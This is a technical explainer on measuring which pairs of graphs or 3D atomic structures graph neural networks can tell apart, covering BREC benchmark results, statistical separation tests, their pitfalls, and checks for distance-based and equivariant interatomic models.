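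With a single output, the statistic reduces to $T^2 = q\bar{d}^2/s^2$, where $\bar{d}$ is the mean of the differences and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose the mean difference is 0.01. If the standard deviation is also 0.01, $T^2$ is 32, well above the threshold of about 4.2 for one output. If the standard deviation is 0.1, $T^2$ is only 0.32 and the difference could easily be noise.

With 16 outputs, $T^2$ measures the difference in whichever weighted combination of outputs makes it stand out most. Some combination will usually stand out by chance, so the threshold has to be higher:

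$$\frac{(q-1)\,d}{q-d}\,F_{d,\,q-d} = \frac{31 \times 16}{16}\,F_{16,16} = 31 \times 2.33 \approx 72.34.$$

$F_{16,16}$ is the value that a variable following the F-distribution with 16 and 16 degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. The first factor falls from 256 with 17 copies to 31 with 32 copies and 21 with 64. With 16 copies or fewer, the matrix $S$ has no inverse, so the test does not work.

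Wang and Zhang run every experiment with ten random seeds and report the best result. They accept a network's results only if the network passes the same-graph check on every graph.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, a network that cannot separate a pair still has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. False alarms seem to be rarer in practice. PPGN, a network modeled on 3-WL that cannot separate any pair 3-WL can't, separated 50 Regular pairs, the same number as 3-WL. With a 5% error rate, it would also have appeared to separate four or five of the other 90, and choosing the best of ten seeds would have made such false alarms more likely.

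### Results in 2024

Wang and Zhang tested 16 networks and seven reference procedures. The table shows 3-WL and a selection of the networks.

| Method | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| KP-GNN | 60 | 106 | 98 | 11 | 275 |
| GSN | 60 | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
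| DropGNN | 52 | 41 | 82 | 2 | 177 |
| NGNN | 59 | 48 | 59 | 0 | 166 |
| Graphormer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 |

I²-GNN, which runs message passing on subgraphs, separated 281 pairs, the most of any network. It might have separated more, but Wang and Zhang skipped some hard pairs for networks that needed too much time or memory. For I²-GNN, they skipped 60 pairs: the 20 with the 4-vertex condition and the 40 CFI pairs that 3-WL cannot separate.

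The totals also hide differences between families. I²-GNN beat 3-WL overall because it separated twice as many Regular pairs, but it separated only about a third as many CFI pairs. GSN, which receives counts of small subgraphs, did nearly as well as I²-GNN on Regular pairs but separated no CFI pairs.

To find out whether a low score came from the architecture or from the trained network, Wang and Zhang also wrote an exact version of each method, with hash functions in place of the learned layers. Graphormer is a transformer that uses the shortest-path distances between nodes. Its exact version separated 83 pairs, four more than the trained network, so the architecture accounts for nearly all of its failures. The exact version of PPGN is 3-WL, which separated 37 more pairs than the trained network did, all of them CFI pairs. PPGN's architecture can therefore separate these pairs, even though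 the trained network did not.

### Later results

*Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (Ma, Pal and colleagues, 2025) tested PPGT, a transformer that receives the probabilities of random walks between nodes. It separated 234 pairs. An earlier version separated only 8 CFI pairs, but adding sines and cosines of each probability to the input raised this to 24. The sines and cosines contain no new information about the graph, but they make small differences between probabilities easier for the network to use.

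Flora, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks*, studied how much of such precomputed information a transformer needs. Given only the effective resistance between each pair of nodes, the transformer separated 217 pairs of graphs. Effective resistance is the electrical resistance there would be between two nodes if every edge were a resistor. With a related distance, the transformer separated 220 pairs. Another common choice is to use the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. The transformer separated 32% of the pairs using the parts that belong to the first two eigenvalues, and 48% using those for the first seven.

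Combining methods can increase the number of pairs separated, because different methods fail on different pairs. I²-GNN and PPGT together separated 304 pairs. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026) cites a result of 76.25%, or 305 pairs, for PPGN with added counts of local patterns. The paper also finds that simple numerical properties of graphs, such as the average time a random walk takes to go from one node to another and back, also fail on different pairs and so complement each other.

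A larger improvement came from running the network on edges. In *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman*, Yang (2026) applies a 3-WL-style network to the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. With random, untrained weights, the network separated 359 of the 400 pairs and all 105 pairs of graphs in SR25.

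| Method | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGT | 60 | 50 | 100 | 24 | 234 |
| N²GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 27 | 287 |
| I²-GNN with PPGT | 60 | 120 | 100 | 24 | 304 |
| Yang's line-graph network | 60 | 139 | 100 | 60 | 359 |

The method's gain over exact 3-WL on the original graphs is entirely in the Regular family. The 41 pairs it does not distinguish are one distance-regular pair and the 40 CFI pairs that 3-WL also fails to distinguish. The method needs more computation because it keeps a vector for every pair of edges. An SR25 graph has 25 nodes and 150 edges, so it has 625 ordered pairs of nodes but 22,500 ordered pairs of edges.

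### A check without a statistical test

Yang's network did not go through the test with Hotelling's statistic. Yang ran it on four versions of each graph, the stored one and three with random renumberings, and measured distances between the output vectors. Let $B$ be the smallest distance between any version of $G$ and any version of $H$. Let $W_G$ and $W_H$ be the largest distances between two versions of the same graph. The pair counts as separated only if

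$$B - \max(W_G, W_H) - \tau > 0, \qquad \tau \approx 0.0027.$$

Suppose the closest outputs of the two graphs are 0.020 apart, and renumbering moves the outputs of either graph by at most 0.003. The left side is then $0.020 - 0.003 - 0.0027 = 0.0143$, so the pair counts as separated. If renumbering moved the outputs by 0.018, the result would be negative.

This rule makes no assumption about the noise distribution, and it needs four copies instead of 32. It uses the worst case among these copies, so one unstable output is enough to reject a pair. Yang also used 64-bit arithmetic and one fixed seed for the whole run, whereas the official score is the best of ten seeds.

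Strictly speaking, 359 and 281 are results of different tests. The 359 figure is still well supported, because Yang also ran the exact version of the method and got the same result on every pair. In one control, the network did not separate a hexagon from a renumbered copy of itself. In another, it did not separate a triangle from a star of three edges, as expected, because these different graphs have the same line graph.

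The tolerance $\tau$ comes from the official test. According to Yang, that test adds $10^{-7}$ to the variances in $S$, which, with the threshold of 72.34, implies a minimum difference of about 0.0027. Rounding errors are usually much smaller than this, which may explain why PPGN produced no apparent false alarms.

*Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) uses a similar check for a descriptor calculated from a graph. Two graphs count as separated if any entry of their descriptors differs by more than $10^{-6}$ and three random renumberings of each graph leave its descriptor unchanged.

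### How the results can mislead

A fixed threshold can give completely wrong scores if it isn't also checked on copies of the same graph. Wang and Zhang counted a pair as separated whenever the average outputs differed by more than a chosen amount. They then applied the same rule to pairs of copies of one graph, where any separation is an error.

| Network | Different graphs, threshold 0.0001 | Same graph, threshold 0.0001 | Different graphs, threshold 0.1 | Same graph, threshold 0.1 | Paired test |
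|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGNN | 331 | 160 | 191 | 25 | 166 |
| PPGN | 392 | 189 | 339 | 107 | 233 |
| GNN-AK | 234 | 18 | 128 | 0 | 222 |
| DropGNN | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 177 |

No single threshold works for all four. Raising the threshold to 0.1 removes the false separations for GNN-AK but also many real ones, and PPGN still separates 107 graphs from themselves.

Setting a threshold for each pair from one same-graph comparison isn't enough either. That method counted 315 pairs as separated by PPGN, at least 45 more than its architecture can separate. Wang and Zhang therefore describe a version that makes $2p$ same-graph comparisons and uses the largest statistic as the threshold. They give its false-alarm rate as $1/2^{2p}$, but this treats the comparisons as independent when they all involve the same test statistic. If the network cannot separate the graphs, all $2p+1$ statistics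 have the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the largest, so the rate is $1/(2p+1)$. For $p = 10$, that is one in 21 instead of about one in a million.

When the result depends on a very small difference, repeating the run in 64-bit arithmetic with the same weights can show whether rounding caused it. A difference caused by rounding should shrink by a factor of several hundred million, while a real one will hardly change.

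A network can also fail because it has too few layers. Wang and Zhang stopped 3-WL after different numbers of rounds:

| Rounds of 3-WL | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 193 | 209 | 217 | 264 | 270 |

A three-layer network that imitates 3-WL can therefore separate at most 217 pairs, while the same architecture with five layers could separate up to 270. More layers do not always help a trained network, because its node vectors may become too similar. Wang and Zhang chose the depth separately for each network of this kind.

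Randomised networks need more runs because their output varies even when the numbering stays the same. DropGNN, for example, deletes random nodes from many copies of the graph and combines the results. It separated 177 pairs with 100 samples per graph, 242 with 400 and 260 with 1,200. The last figure exceeds the theoretical limit of 251 that Wang and Zhang give for the method. Either this limit is too low for a method that can delete several nodes at once, or some of the separations are false positives.

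Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, calculate how many runs are enough for networks with random node features. Suppose that the average outputs for two graphs differ by at least $\Delta$, that the network's output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any node's feature, and that no two features are more than $D$ apart. Comparing the averages of two independent batches then gives the wrong answer with probability at most $\alpha$ if each batch has more than

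$$\frac{8L^2D^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

runs. Halving the gap between the outputs therefore requires four times as many runs. One also needs two independent batches when comparing a graph with itself, because reusing the same random numbers would hide the noise. For some pairs that 3-WL can separate, Nerem and colleagues prove that the number of runs must grow exponentially with the size of the graphs if the random features take a fixed number of values. A failure after 32 runs therefore doesn't prove that a randomised network could never separate a pair.

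Training on each pair also affects what a success means. Wang and Zhang compared trained networks with the same networks at their random starting weights.

| Network | Random weights | After training on each pair |
|---|---|---|
| GSN | 254 | 254 |
| I²-GNN | 267 | 281 |
| DS-GNN | 80 | 222 |
| δ-k-LGNN | 58 | 216 |
| DropGNN | 8 | 177 |

Training accounts for nearly all of DropGNN's score and none of GSN's. DropGNN's result shows that training can find weights that separate two particular graphs when that is the only goal. A network trained instead to predict solubility may give both graphs the same output.

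Some published scores cover only part of BREC. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) reports 56 separated pairs out of the first 260, because highly symmetric graphs made the full run require too much computation. The families differ so much in difficulty that this result is not comparable to a score on all 400 pairs.

### Building pairs from one's own data

A high BREC score is a poor guide to accuracy on molecules. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, I²-GNN separated 47 more pairs than PPGT, but its average error on the ZINC molecules was 0.083, compared with 0.057 for PPGT. BREC graphs have no atom or bond types, and many of them could not be molecules. Each node in the SR25 graphs, for instance, has 12 neighbours, while a carbon atom has at most four. A chemist can therefore better judge whether a network confuses ring systems by testing it on them than by checking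 its BREC score.

The collisions found by a dataset audit are the best pairs to start with, because the network is likely to receive similar structures again. If there are too few, one can list all small structures that obey the rules of the field and group them by colour counts, as Wang and Zhang did with ten-node graphs. For molecules, these rules include the number of bonds each element can form. One can also rearrange the bonds of a known structure to look for another with the same colour counts, as with decalin and bicyclopentyl. An exact isomorphism test should then confirm that the structures in each pair differ.

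Both graphs in a pair should have the same colour counts in the form that the network receives. Otherwise the network may separate them by something simpler than the structure under study, such as the number of oxygen atoms. Counting the different cores is also important, because attaching a chlorine atom or a methyl group at matching positions of decalin and bicyclopentyl produces many new pairs that all test nearly the same thing. A set of a thousand such pairs would repeat the mistake of EXP. Sorting the pairs by core, and by whether 3-WL separates them, makes it easier to see where a network fails.

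The set also needs controls with known answers. The table gives a small set for networks that receive molecules as bond graphs, without hydrogens or stereochemical labels.

| Pair | Message-passing network | What the pair checks |
|---|---|---|
| Decalin and renumbered decalin | must not separate | rounding and dependence on numbering |
| *cis*- and *trans*-decalin | must not separate | information that enters the input unnoticed |
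| Hexane and cyclohexane | should separate | whether the network and the test work |
| Decalin and bicyclopentyl | cannot separate | whether a stronger network detects ring size |
| Decaprismane and dodecahedrane | cannot separate | the same for larger, highly symmetric molecules |

A plain GIN with identical node features is a useful control for the whole set, because it cannot separate any pair with equal colour counts. If it does separate such a pair, the input or the test has an error. *CLEARMIND* (2026) uses this limit of the plain network to show that its added features account for every BREC pair that its own network separates. *Diversity Curves for Graph Representation Learning* (2026) also includes pairs of isomorphic graphs, to check that the chosen tolerance does not separate them.

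All preprocessing has to run again after each renumbering, as it does after a reflection. For a network without randomness, four copies of each graph and Yang's rule are a reasonable start, with the tolerance adjusted to the scale of the outputs. A randomised network needs many more copies, and comparing the averages of independent batches is safer.

It is best to run the set twice. The first run trains a new network on each pair and shows whether the architecture can separate the two graphs in practice. The second run uses the finished network, already trained on its real task, and compares both its predictions and the vectors just before the final prediction. If the vectors differ but the predictions agree, the distinction is lost only in the last layer. If only the first run separates decalin from bicyclopentyl, the architecture can tell them apart, but training on the real task either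 didn't require the distinction or failed to find the right weights.

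## Testing distance-based networks on atoms in three dimensions

Hard pairs of bond graphs are of little use for testing models that simulate atoms, because these models usually receive the atoms' positions instead of a list of bonds. Many of them connect every two atoms within a cutoff distance and label each edge with its length. A distance-based network, such as SchNet, uses only these lengths and the types of the atoms. Distances contain much more information than a list of bonds, but such a network still cannot tell some structures apart. A version of colour refinement that includes distances identifies these structures.

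### Colour refinement with distances

Each atom starts with a colour that stands for its element. In every round, the colour of each neighbour enters the HASH together with its distance $d_{vw}$:

$$c_v^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c_v^{(t)},\, \{\!\!\{\, (c_w^{(t)}, d_{vw}) : w \in N(v) \,\}\!\!\}\big).$$

If two structures have the same colour counts after every round, no distance-based network separates them, by the same induction as for bond graphs.

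Several rounds can reveal more than a list of distances. In a triangle with corners A, B and C, the first round gives A the lengths AB and AC. In the second round, the colour that A receives from B includes the length BC, and the three lengths determine all the angles. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti confirmed that SchNet can learn the angles of triangles of varying shape, although its input contains only distances.

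*On the Expressive Power of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, Bodnar and colleagues, 2023) points out, however, that distances add no information when all edges have the same length. The test then gives the same result as ordinary colour refinement. With a cutoff that includes only nearest neighbours, it cannot distinguish two equilateral triangles from a regular hexagon with sides of the same length.

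### Five points that need two rounds

A distance-based network can distinguish two structures in the next round even when each atom in one has the same list of distances as a matching atom in the other. Both structures here contain four points of the same type, at (1, 1, 0), (−1, −1, 0), (2, 0, 2) and (−2, 0, −2). The fifth point is at (0, 1, 1) in one structure and (0, 1, −1) in the other. The table gives the squared distances from each point to the other four.

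| Point | With (0, 1, 1) | With (0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2, 6, 8, 14 | 2, 6, 8, 14 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | 6, 6, 8, 14 | 6, 6, 8, 14 |
| (2, 0, 2) | 6, 6, 14, 32 | 6, 14, 14, 32 |
| (−2, 0, −2) | 6, 14, 14, 32 | 6, 6, 14, 32 |
| Fifth point | 2, 6, 6, 14 | 2, 6, 6, 14 |

Both columns contain the same five lists, so the colour counts agree after one round. A one-layer distance-based network therefore gives both structures the same output. The pointwise distance distribution used for crystals consists of these same lists, so it would not tell the structures apart either.

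In the second round, the colours show which list each neighbour has. The point (1, 1, 0) has a neighbour with the list 6, 6, 14, 32. The squared distance to that neighbour is 6 in one structure and 14 in the other, so (1, 1, 0) gets a different colour in each structure, which distinguishes the two.

Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti also used this pair to check a formula that other researchers had proposed for approximating any function with the right symmetries. The formula relies on unordered lists of dot products between the points, and these lists are too similar in the two structures for it to reproduce a simple target function whose values for the two differ by 192. So a theorem about what an architecture can do in principle doesn't guarantee that a particular implementation can do it.

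### Swapped distances

Distance-based networks cannot tell some pairs of structures apart, no matter how many rounds they run or how large the cutoff is. The triangles and the hexagon form such a pair for certain placements of the triangles.

In a regular hexagon with sides of length 1, each corner has two others at distance 1, two at $\sqrt{3}$ and one at 2. A second structure consists of two parallel triangles with sides of length 1, one directly above the other and turned by 60°, with a gap of $\sqrt{8/3} \approx 1.63$ between them. Each corner has two others at distance 1 in its own triangle. The squared horizontal distances to the corners of the other triangle are 1/3, 1/3 and 4/3. Adding the squared gap, 8/3, gives 3, 3 and 4, so the actual distances are $\sqrt{3}$, $\sqrt{3}$ and 2.

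All twelve corners have the same list, so they have the same colour in every round. A shorter cutoff doesn't help, because it removes the same entries from every list. But the structures differ, since only the hexagon is flat. The edges of length 1 form a ring in the hexagon and two triangles in the other structure, while the edges of length $\sqrt{3}$ form two triangles in the hexagon and a ring in the other structure. Colour refinement misses this difference because it counts the edges of each length at a corner without recording how they connect.

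Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti's construction produces whole families of such pairs. It begins with a row of atoms that repeats after a length $p$ along the $x$ axis. Each repeat contains the three points

$$C^{\pm} = \left(\tfrac{p}{4},\, c_y,\, \pm c_z\right), \qquad W = \left(\tfrac{p}{2},\, w_y,\, w_z\right), \qquad V = (v_x,\, v_y,\, 0),$$

and a partner of the same element for each of them. The partner of a point $(x, y, z)$ is at $(p/2 + x,\, y,\, -z)$. One structure uses $C^+$ and the other $C^-$.

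$C$ lies halfway along $x$ between $W$ and its partner, which have heights $w_z$ and $-w_z$. Changing the height of $C$ from $c_z$ to $-c_z$ therefore swaps its distances to these two atoms. Its distances to $V$ and the partner of $V$ stay the same, because those atoms have height zero. The partner of $C$ undergoes the opposite swap, so every atom keeps the same list of distances to atoms of each type. Each atom also has the same colour as its partner, so later rounds cannot detect the swap. The structures still differ, because the $W$ atom closer to $C$ is now at a different distance from $V$.

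Bending $P$ repeats of the row into a closed ring gives a finite structure. A point $(x, y, z)$ moves to radius $Pp/2\pi + y$ and angle $2\pi x/(Pp)$, and keeps its height $z$. The distance between two points on the ring depends only on their $y$ values and on how far apart they are in $x$ and $z$, so the swapped distances still match. One repeat gives six atoms, as many as in ethene, and two give twelve, as many as in four water molecules.

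Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti found two distorted ethene molecules that no distance-based network can tell apart. Their energies are about 1 electronvolt (eV) above that of the normal molecule. They also built a pair of carbon crystals, about 2 eV per atom less stable than diamond, that these networks cannot tell apart even with an infinite cutoff and therefore an unlimited number of distances.

Exact pairs of this kind are rare. Not counting shifts of the whole row, the six atoms in one repeat have 15 independent coordinates and lengths, and the construction leaves only seven of them free. Randomly placed atoms would almost never meet the eight conditions that fix the rest.

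*On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes more generally where distance-based networks can fail. Its test runs colour refinement with distances, gives every colour a weight, and calculates the centre of mass. If different weights can produce different centres, a distance-based network with all atoms joined and enough layers can separate the structure from every other, because two distinct centres act as fixed reference points for locating the atoms. The network can fail only if the centre is the same for all weights, as in the hexagon, where every corner has the same colour.

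Li and colleagues looked for such symmetric cases in QM9 and in ModelNet40, a collection of 3D object shapes. Even when they allowed for small deviations from exact symmetry, less than 0.1% of the structures were affected.

### The water-tetramer experiment

Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti used two repeats of their construction to build three pairs of water tetramers (clusters of four molecules). Small clusters matter because some accurate models of liquid water add up corrections for pairs and triples of molecules, and researchers have become interested in adding corrections for groups of four.

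The training data came from 10,000 clusters of two water molecules, 5,000 of three and 2,000 of four. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti took the clusters of two and three from the data behind MB-pol, a model of water, and the clusters of four from a high-temperature simulation. They chose clusters that differed from one another as much as possible, and calculated all energies with the same quantum-mechanical method, B3LYP.

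They compared SchNet with a model based on SOAP, a description of each atom's surroundings that includes the angles between its neighbours. In SchNet, the features of atom $i$ after each step are sums over its neighbours,

$$\xi_q^{(k+1)}(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \xi_q^{(k)}(j)\, W_q(d_{ij}),$$

where $W_q$ is a learned function of distance. The SOAP model instead uses functions of two distances and the angle between them. It predicts the energy of a new cluster from its similarity to the training clusters. Neither model was specially tuned for the task.

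Both models' errors on 2,000 ordinary test clusters fell steadily as the training set grew. On the degenerate pairs, only the SOAP model's error fell below the lowest error a distance-based network can reach. The table shows how this limit arises. Its energies are relative to four separate water molecules.

| Pair | Energies (eV) | Half the gap (eV) | Energies above the most stable tetramer (eV) |
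|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 and 2.43 | 1.675 | 0.53 and 3.88 |
| 2 | 0.39 and 2.07 | 0.84 | 1.84 and 3.52 |
| 3 | −0.65 and 0.04 | 0.345 | 0.80 and 1.49 |

A distance-based network does best by predicting the mean energy of each pair, which is wrong by half the gap for both structures. The lowest possible root-mean-square error on all six structures is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.675^2 + 0.84^2 + 0.345^2}{3}} = \sqrt{1.21} = 1.10 \text{ eV}.$$

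More data, more layers or a larger cutoff cannot reduce this error, but it depends strongly on the choice of pairs. Pair 1 contributes more than three quarters of the total squared error, and the lowest possible error for pair 3 alone is 0.345 eV.

The SOAP model separated all the pairs, but its error on them was still much larger than on the ordinary test clusters. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti suggest this may be because structures that differ only in their angles are harder to learn. Angle-based descriptors also have their own degenerate pairs, as Domina and Ceriotti recount, so a model that passes this test may still fail on others.

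### What the pairs mean for simulations

None of the six tetramers is an equilibrium structure. The one at −0.92 eV is a mildly distorted form of the most stable tetramer, which is at −1.45 eV. In a classical simulation at room temperature, each of the cluster's 30 vibrations has about 0.013 eV of potential energy on average, or about 0.4 eV in total. The cluster could therefore reach energies close to that of the mildly distorted structure, which is 0.53 eV above the minimum. The other structure in pair 1, at 3.88 eV, is much too high in energy for the cluster to reach.

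Even in pair 3, the energies are 0.80 and 1.49 eV above the minimum. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti describe both structures as more stable than four separate molecules, although the value of 0.04 eV makes one of them slightly less stable. A simulation near equilibrium is unlikely to visit both structures in any of the three pairs, so 1.1 eV is not an estimate of its typical error.

The limit matters more in simulations of reactions or at high temperatures, and in searches for new stable structures. A network trained mainly on low-energy clusters might correctly predict −0.92 eV for the mildly distorted tetramer. It would then have to predict the same energy for the other structure in the pair, an error of 3.35 eV, and a search could wrongly classify that structure as stable.

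By varying the parameters of the construction, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti found hundreds of such pairs with energies comparable to the energy needed to pull the cluster apart. Structures close to one of these pairs are also harder to learn, because a network can separate them only if its output changes sharply over small distances, and this takes more training data. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti suggest that this may partly explain why networks that use angles or directions often do better, but their experiment does not establish it.

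Limited geometric information can also distort simulations run with other models. *Unveiling defect motifs in amorphous GeSe using machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports that models limited to an atom and two neighbours at a time produced too many flat four-membered rings in a simulated glass.

### The geometric Weisfeiler–Leman test

Many newer networks pass both numbers and arrows between atoms. The numbers, such as distances and angles, are invariant, meaning they stay the same when the whole structure rotates. The arrows are equivariant, meaning they rotate with the structure. Joshi and colleagues designed a version of colour refinement for such networks, called the geometric Weisfeiler–Leman test.

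Each atom $i$ has a colour $c_i$ and a geometric record $g_i$. In every round, the atom collects its neighbours' colours and records, along with the arrow $\vec{x}_{ij}$ that connects it to each neighbour $j$:

$$g_i^{(t)} = \Big(c_i^{(t-1)},\, g_i^{(t-1)},\, \{\!\!\{ (c_j^{(t-1)},\, g_j^{(t-1)},\, \vec{x}_{ij}) : j \in N(i) \}\!\!\}\Big), \qquad c_i^{(t)} = \text{I-HASH}\big(g_i^{(t)}\big).$$

I-HASH gives two records the same colour if and only if some rotation or reflection turns one into the other. As with ordinary colour refinement, if the test does not distinguish two structures, no network of this type with the same number of layers can distinguish them.

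The test also has an invariant version, in which an atom still uses the arrows to its own neighbours but receives only colours from those neighbours. If only bonded carbons are joined, this version never separates cis- and trans-but-2-ene, because each middle carbon has two neighbours at an angle of 120° in both forms. The full test separates them in two rounds. The first gives each middle carbon a record of the arrow to its end carbon. In the second, the middle carbons exchange these records, which show whether the two ends are on the same side.

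Networks limited to the invariant version can miss large differences in shape. Joshi and colleagues give two five-atom structures with the same neighbourhoods but different overall shapes. The smallest box that encloses one has twice the volume of the smallest box that encloses the other.

If every atom is joined to every other, the two versions are equally powerful, because each neighbourhood already contains the whole structure. Distance-based networks are still weaker, since they use only the lengths of the arrows around each atom, while the invariant version compares the arrows' complete arrangement. With all atoms joined, the invariant version separates the water tetramers in one round, but SchNet cannot separate them with any number of layers.

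Sverdlov and Dym (2024), in *On the Expressive Power of Sparse Geometric MPNNs*, studied structures in which only some atoms are joined and the positions have no special coincidences. A distance-based network can identify such a structure if and only if its edge lengths determine its shape. A network that passes vectors needs only a connected graph, and in three dimensions four sufficiently powerful layers are enough.

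Sverdlov and Dym tested SchNet on two pairs of chains. When they joined only adjacent nodes, it could not distinguish the chains in either pair. It distinguished one pair once they also joined nodes two steps apart, and the other once they joined nodes three steps apart. DimeNet, which also uses angles, distinguished the first pair with only adjacent nodes joined, and the second with nodes up to two steps apart joined.

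### Chains and symmetric neighbourhoods

Joshi and colleagues turned the but-2-ene problem into a test with longer chains. A $k$-chain has $k$ nodes in a straight line and one more at each end, set at an angle to the line. The two end nodes point to the same side in one structure and to opposite sides in the other. To tell the structures apart, some node must receive information from both ends, which takes $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor + 1$ rounds: two for $k = 2$, three for $k = 4$ and seven for $k = 12$.

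Invariant networks that receive only nearby geometry fail on all chains with $k \ge 2$, however many layers they have. They succeed if all nodes are joined, or if the input includes a suitable property of the whole structure. Equivariant networks can succeed, but some need more layers than the test requires. Joshi and colleagues found this for $k = 4$, most clearly with E-GNN, which stores a single vector for each node. Information from distant nodes probably gets lost when a network has to store it in so little space.

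Sverdlov and Dym's own network, EGenNet, stores several vectors for each node. At $k = 4$, it succeeded in all ten runs with three layers. At $k = 12$, it succeeded with seven layers, while the other networks tested needed many more.

A second test by Joshi and colleagues asks whether one layer can detect the orientation of a symmetric neighbourhood. Suppose that $n$ neighbours are evenly spaced on a circle around an atom. Adding up the arrows to them gives zero for any orientation, so a layer that only sums arrows cannot tell one orientation from another. Some networks therefore also use higher-order tensors, which describe finer patterns of direction. In the plane, the part of order $\ell$ adds up $e^{i\ell\theta}$ over the neighbours' angles $\theta$. If the first neighbour is at angle $\alpha$, the sum is

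$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{i\ell(\alpha + 2\pi j/n)} = \begin{cases} n\, e^{i\ell\alpha} & \text{if } n \text{ divides } \ell, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The lowest order that retains the orientation is therefore $\ell = n$. The experimental results matched this for 2, 3, 5 and 10 neighbours. For example, tensors up to order 3 were enough for three neighbours but not for five.

A network that fails this test can still predict energies correctly, because the two neighbourhoods are rotated copies of each other and so have the same energy on their own. Their orientation matters if the predicted property has a direction, or if a later layer needs information about how one neighbourhood is rotated relative to another.

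### Separation experiments in 2026

In *A Complete Geometric Message-Passing Architecture for Point Clouds*, Dym, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested a new, provably complete network on 21 pairs of structures that distance-based networks cannot separate. Seventeen pairs came from Li and colleagues and had up to 40 points per structure. The other four used Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti's construction with one to four repeats. The new network stores ordinary vectors for single points, without higher-order tensors. Their comparison included GeoNGNN, a network by Li and colleagues that runs a distance-based network once for each point, with that point marked. The marked point provides the second reference point that symmetric structures lack.

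The table gives the number of successful runs. Dym and colleagues used 100 sets of random weights for each pair and trained each network from ten different starting points.

| Network | 10 single pairs | 7 combined pairs | 4 swapped-distance pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based, random weights | 0/1000 | 0/700 | 0/400 |
| New network, random weights | 1000/1000 | 700/700 | 400/400 |
| Distance-based, trained | 0/100 | 1/70 | 0/40 |
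| GeoNGNN, trained | 100/100 | 70/70 | 40/40 |
| New network, trained | 100/100 | 70/70 | 40/40 |
| New network with layers of width 4, trained | 75/100 | 29/70 | 25/40 |

The distance-based network's single success came from rounding error, because its outputs were only about $10^{-16}$. With random weights, even the version with width-4 layers separated every pair, but one pair's outputs differed by only $7.7 \times 10^{-12}$. Training did not reliably turn such small differences into correct answers.

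Networks that pass vectors may also fail to separate these pairs. Sverdlov and Dym describe several published pairs as difficult for equivariant networks such as E-GNN, although EGenNet separated them.

### Running the pairs through a current model

The following checks apply to an interatomic model, which predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them.

1. Record what the atoms exchange, the cutoff and the number of layers. *Benchmarking machine-learned interatomic potentials for molecular infrared spectroscopy* (2026) lists SchNet and FieldSchNet as networks without directional features, and PaiNN, SO3Net and MACE as networks with them. All the models it compares use a cutoff of 5 Å. The number of layers varies more. In the settings listed by *Geometric Algebra Meets Cartesian Tensors* (2026), MACE has two, PaiNN and NequIP have four, and SchNet has six. A low number doesn't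 always mean less geometric detail. MACE combines an atom with up to three neighbours in each message, so two layers are often enough for high accuracy, according to *Machine learning interatomic potentials and orientational defects in polymers* (2026).

2. Choose pairs that test different abilities. The table shows what is possible with suitable weights. In the first three rows, the cutoff must be large enough to join all the atoms. The chains consist of argon atoms 4 Å apart with angles of 120° at the ends, so a cutoff of 5 Å joins only adjacent atoms.

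| Pair | Distances only | Distances and angles | Arrows passed between atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point pair | yes, with two layers | yes | yes |
| Hexagon and two triangles | no | yes | yes |
| Water tetramers | no | yes | yes |
| Chains with $k = 2$ | no | no | yes, with two layers |
| Chains with $k = 4$ | no | no | yes, with three layers |

A two-layer MACE model therefore cannot tell the last pair apart, even though its messages include directions. This hardly matters for argon, because the end atoms are at least 16 Å apart and barely interact. It could matter for charged groups at the same distance.

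3. Build the swapped-distance pairs. Dym and colleagues chose a repeat length of 4, which puts $C^{\pm}$ at (1, 0.5, ±1), and placed $W$ at (2, 0.3, 0.7) and $V$ at (0.8, 0.4, 0). Multiplying all the final coordinates by one factor gives realistic distances between atoms without separating the pair. Each atom and its partner must be the same element.

4. Check the structures before running the model. The lists of distances around the atoms should agree to about 14 digits, while the lists of triangles should differ. Save the coordinates in full precision. Rounding them to three decimals makes the matching distances slightly different, and a distance-based network may then separate the pair for the wrong reason.

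5. Include controls. Rotated, shifted and renumbered copies of one structure should all have the same energy. A distance-based network run through the same software should fail on the hexagon and the tetramers.

6. Run the model in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how much the energy varies among the copies. Dym and colleagues counted a pair as separated only if the difference was more than 1,000 times this noise.

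7. Compare energies, not forces. Interatomic models usually calculate forces from the way the energy changes as atoms move. A distance-based network can therefore predict different forces for the two structures in a pair, because the same changes with distance act along different directions. It still gives both structures the same energy.

8. Run the model both with random weights and after training on its real task.

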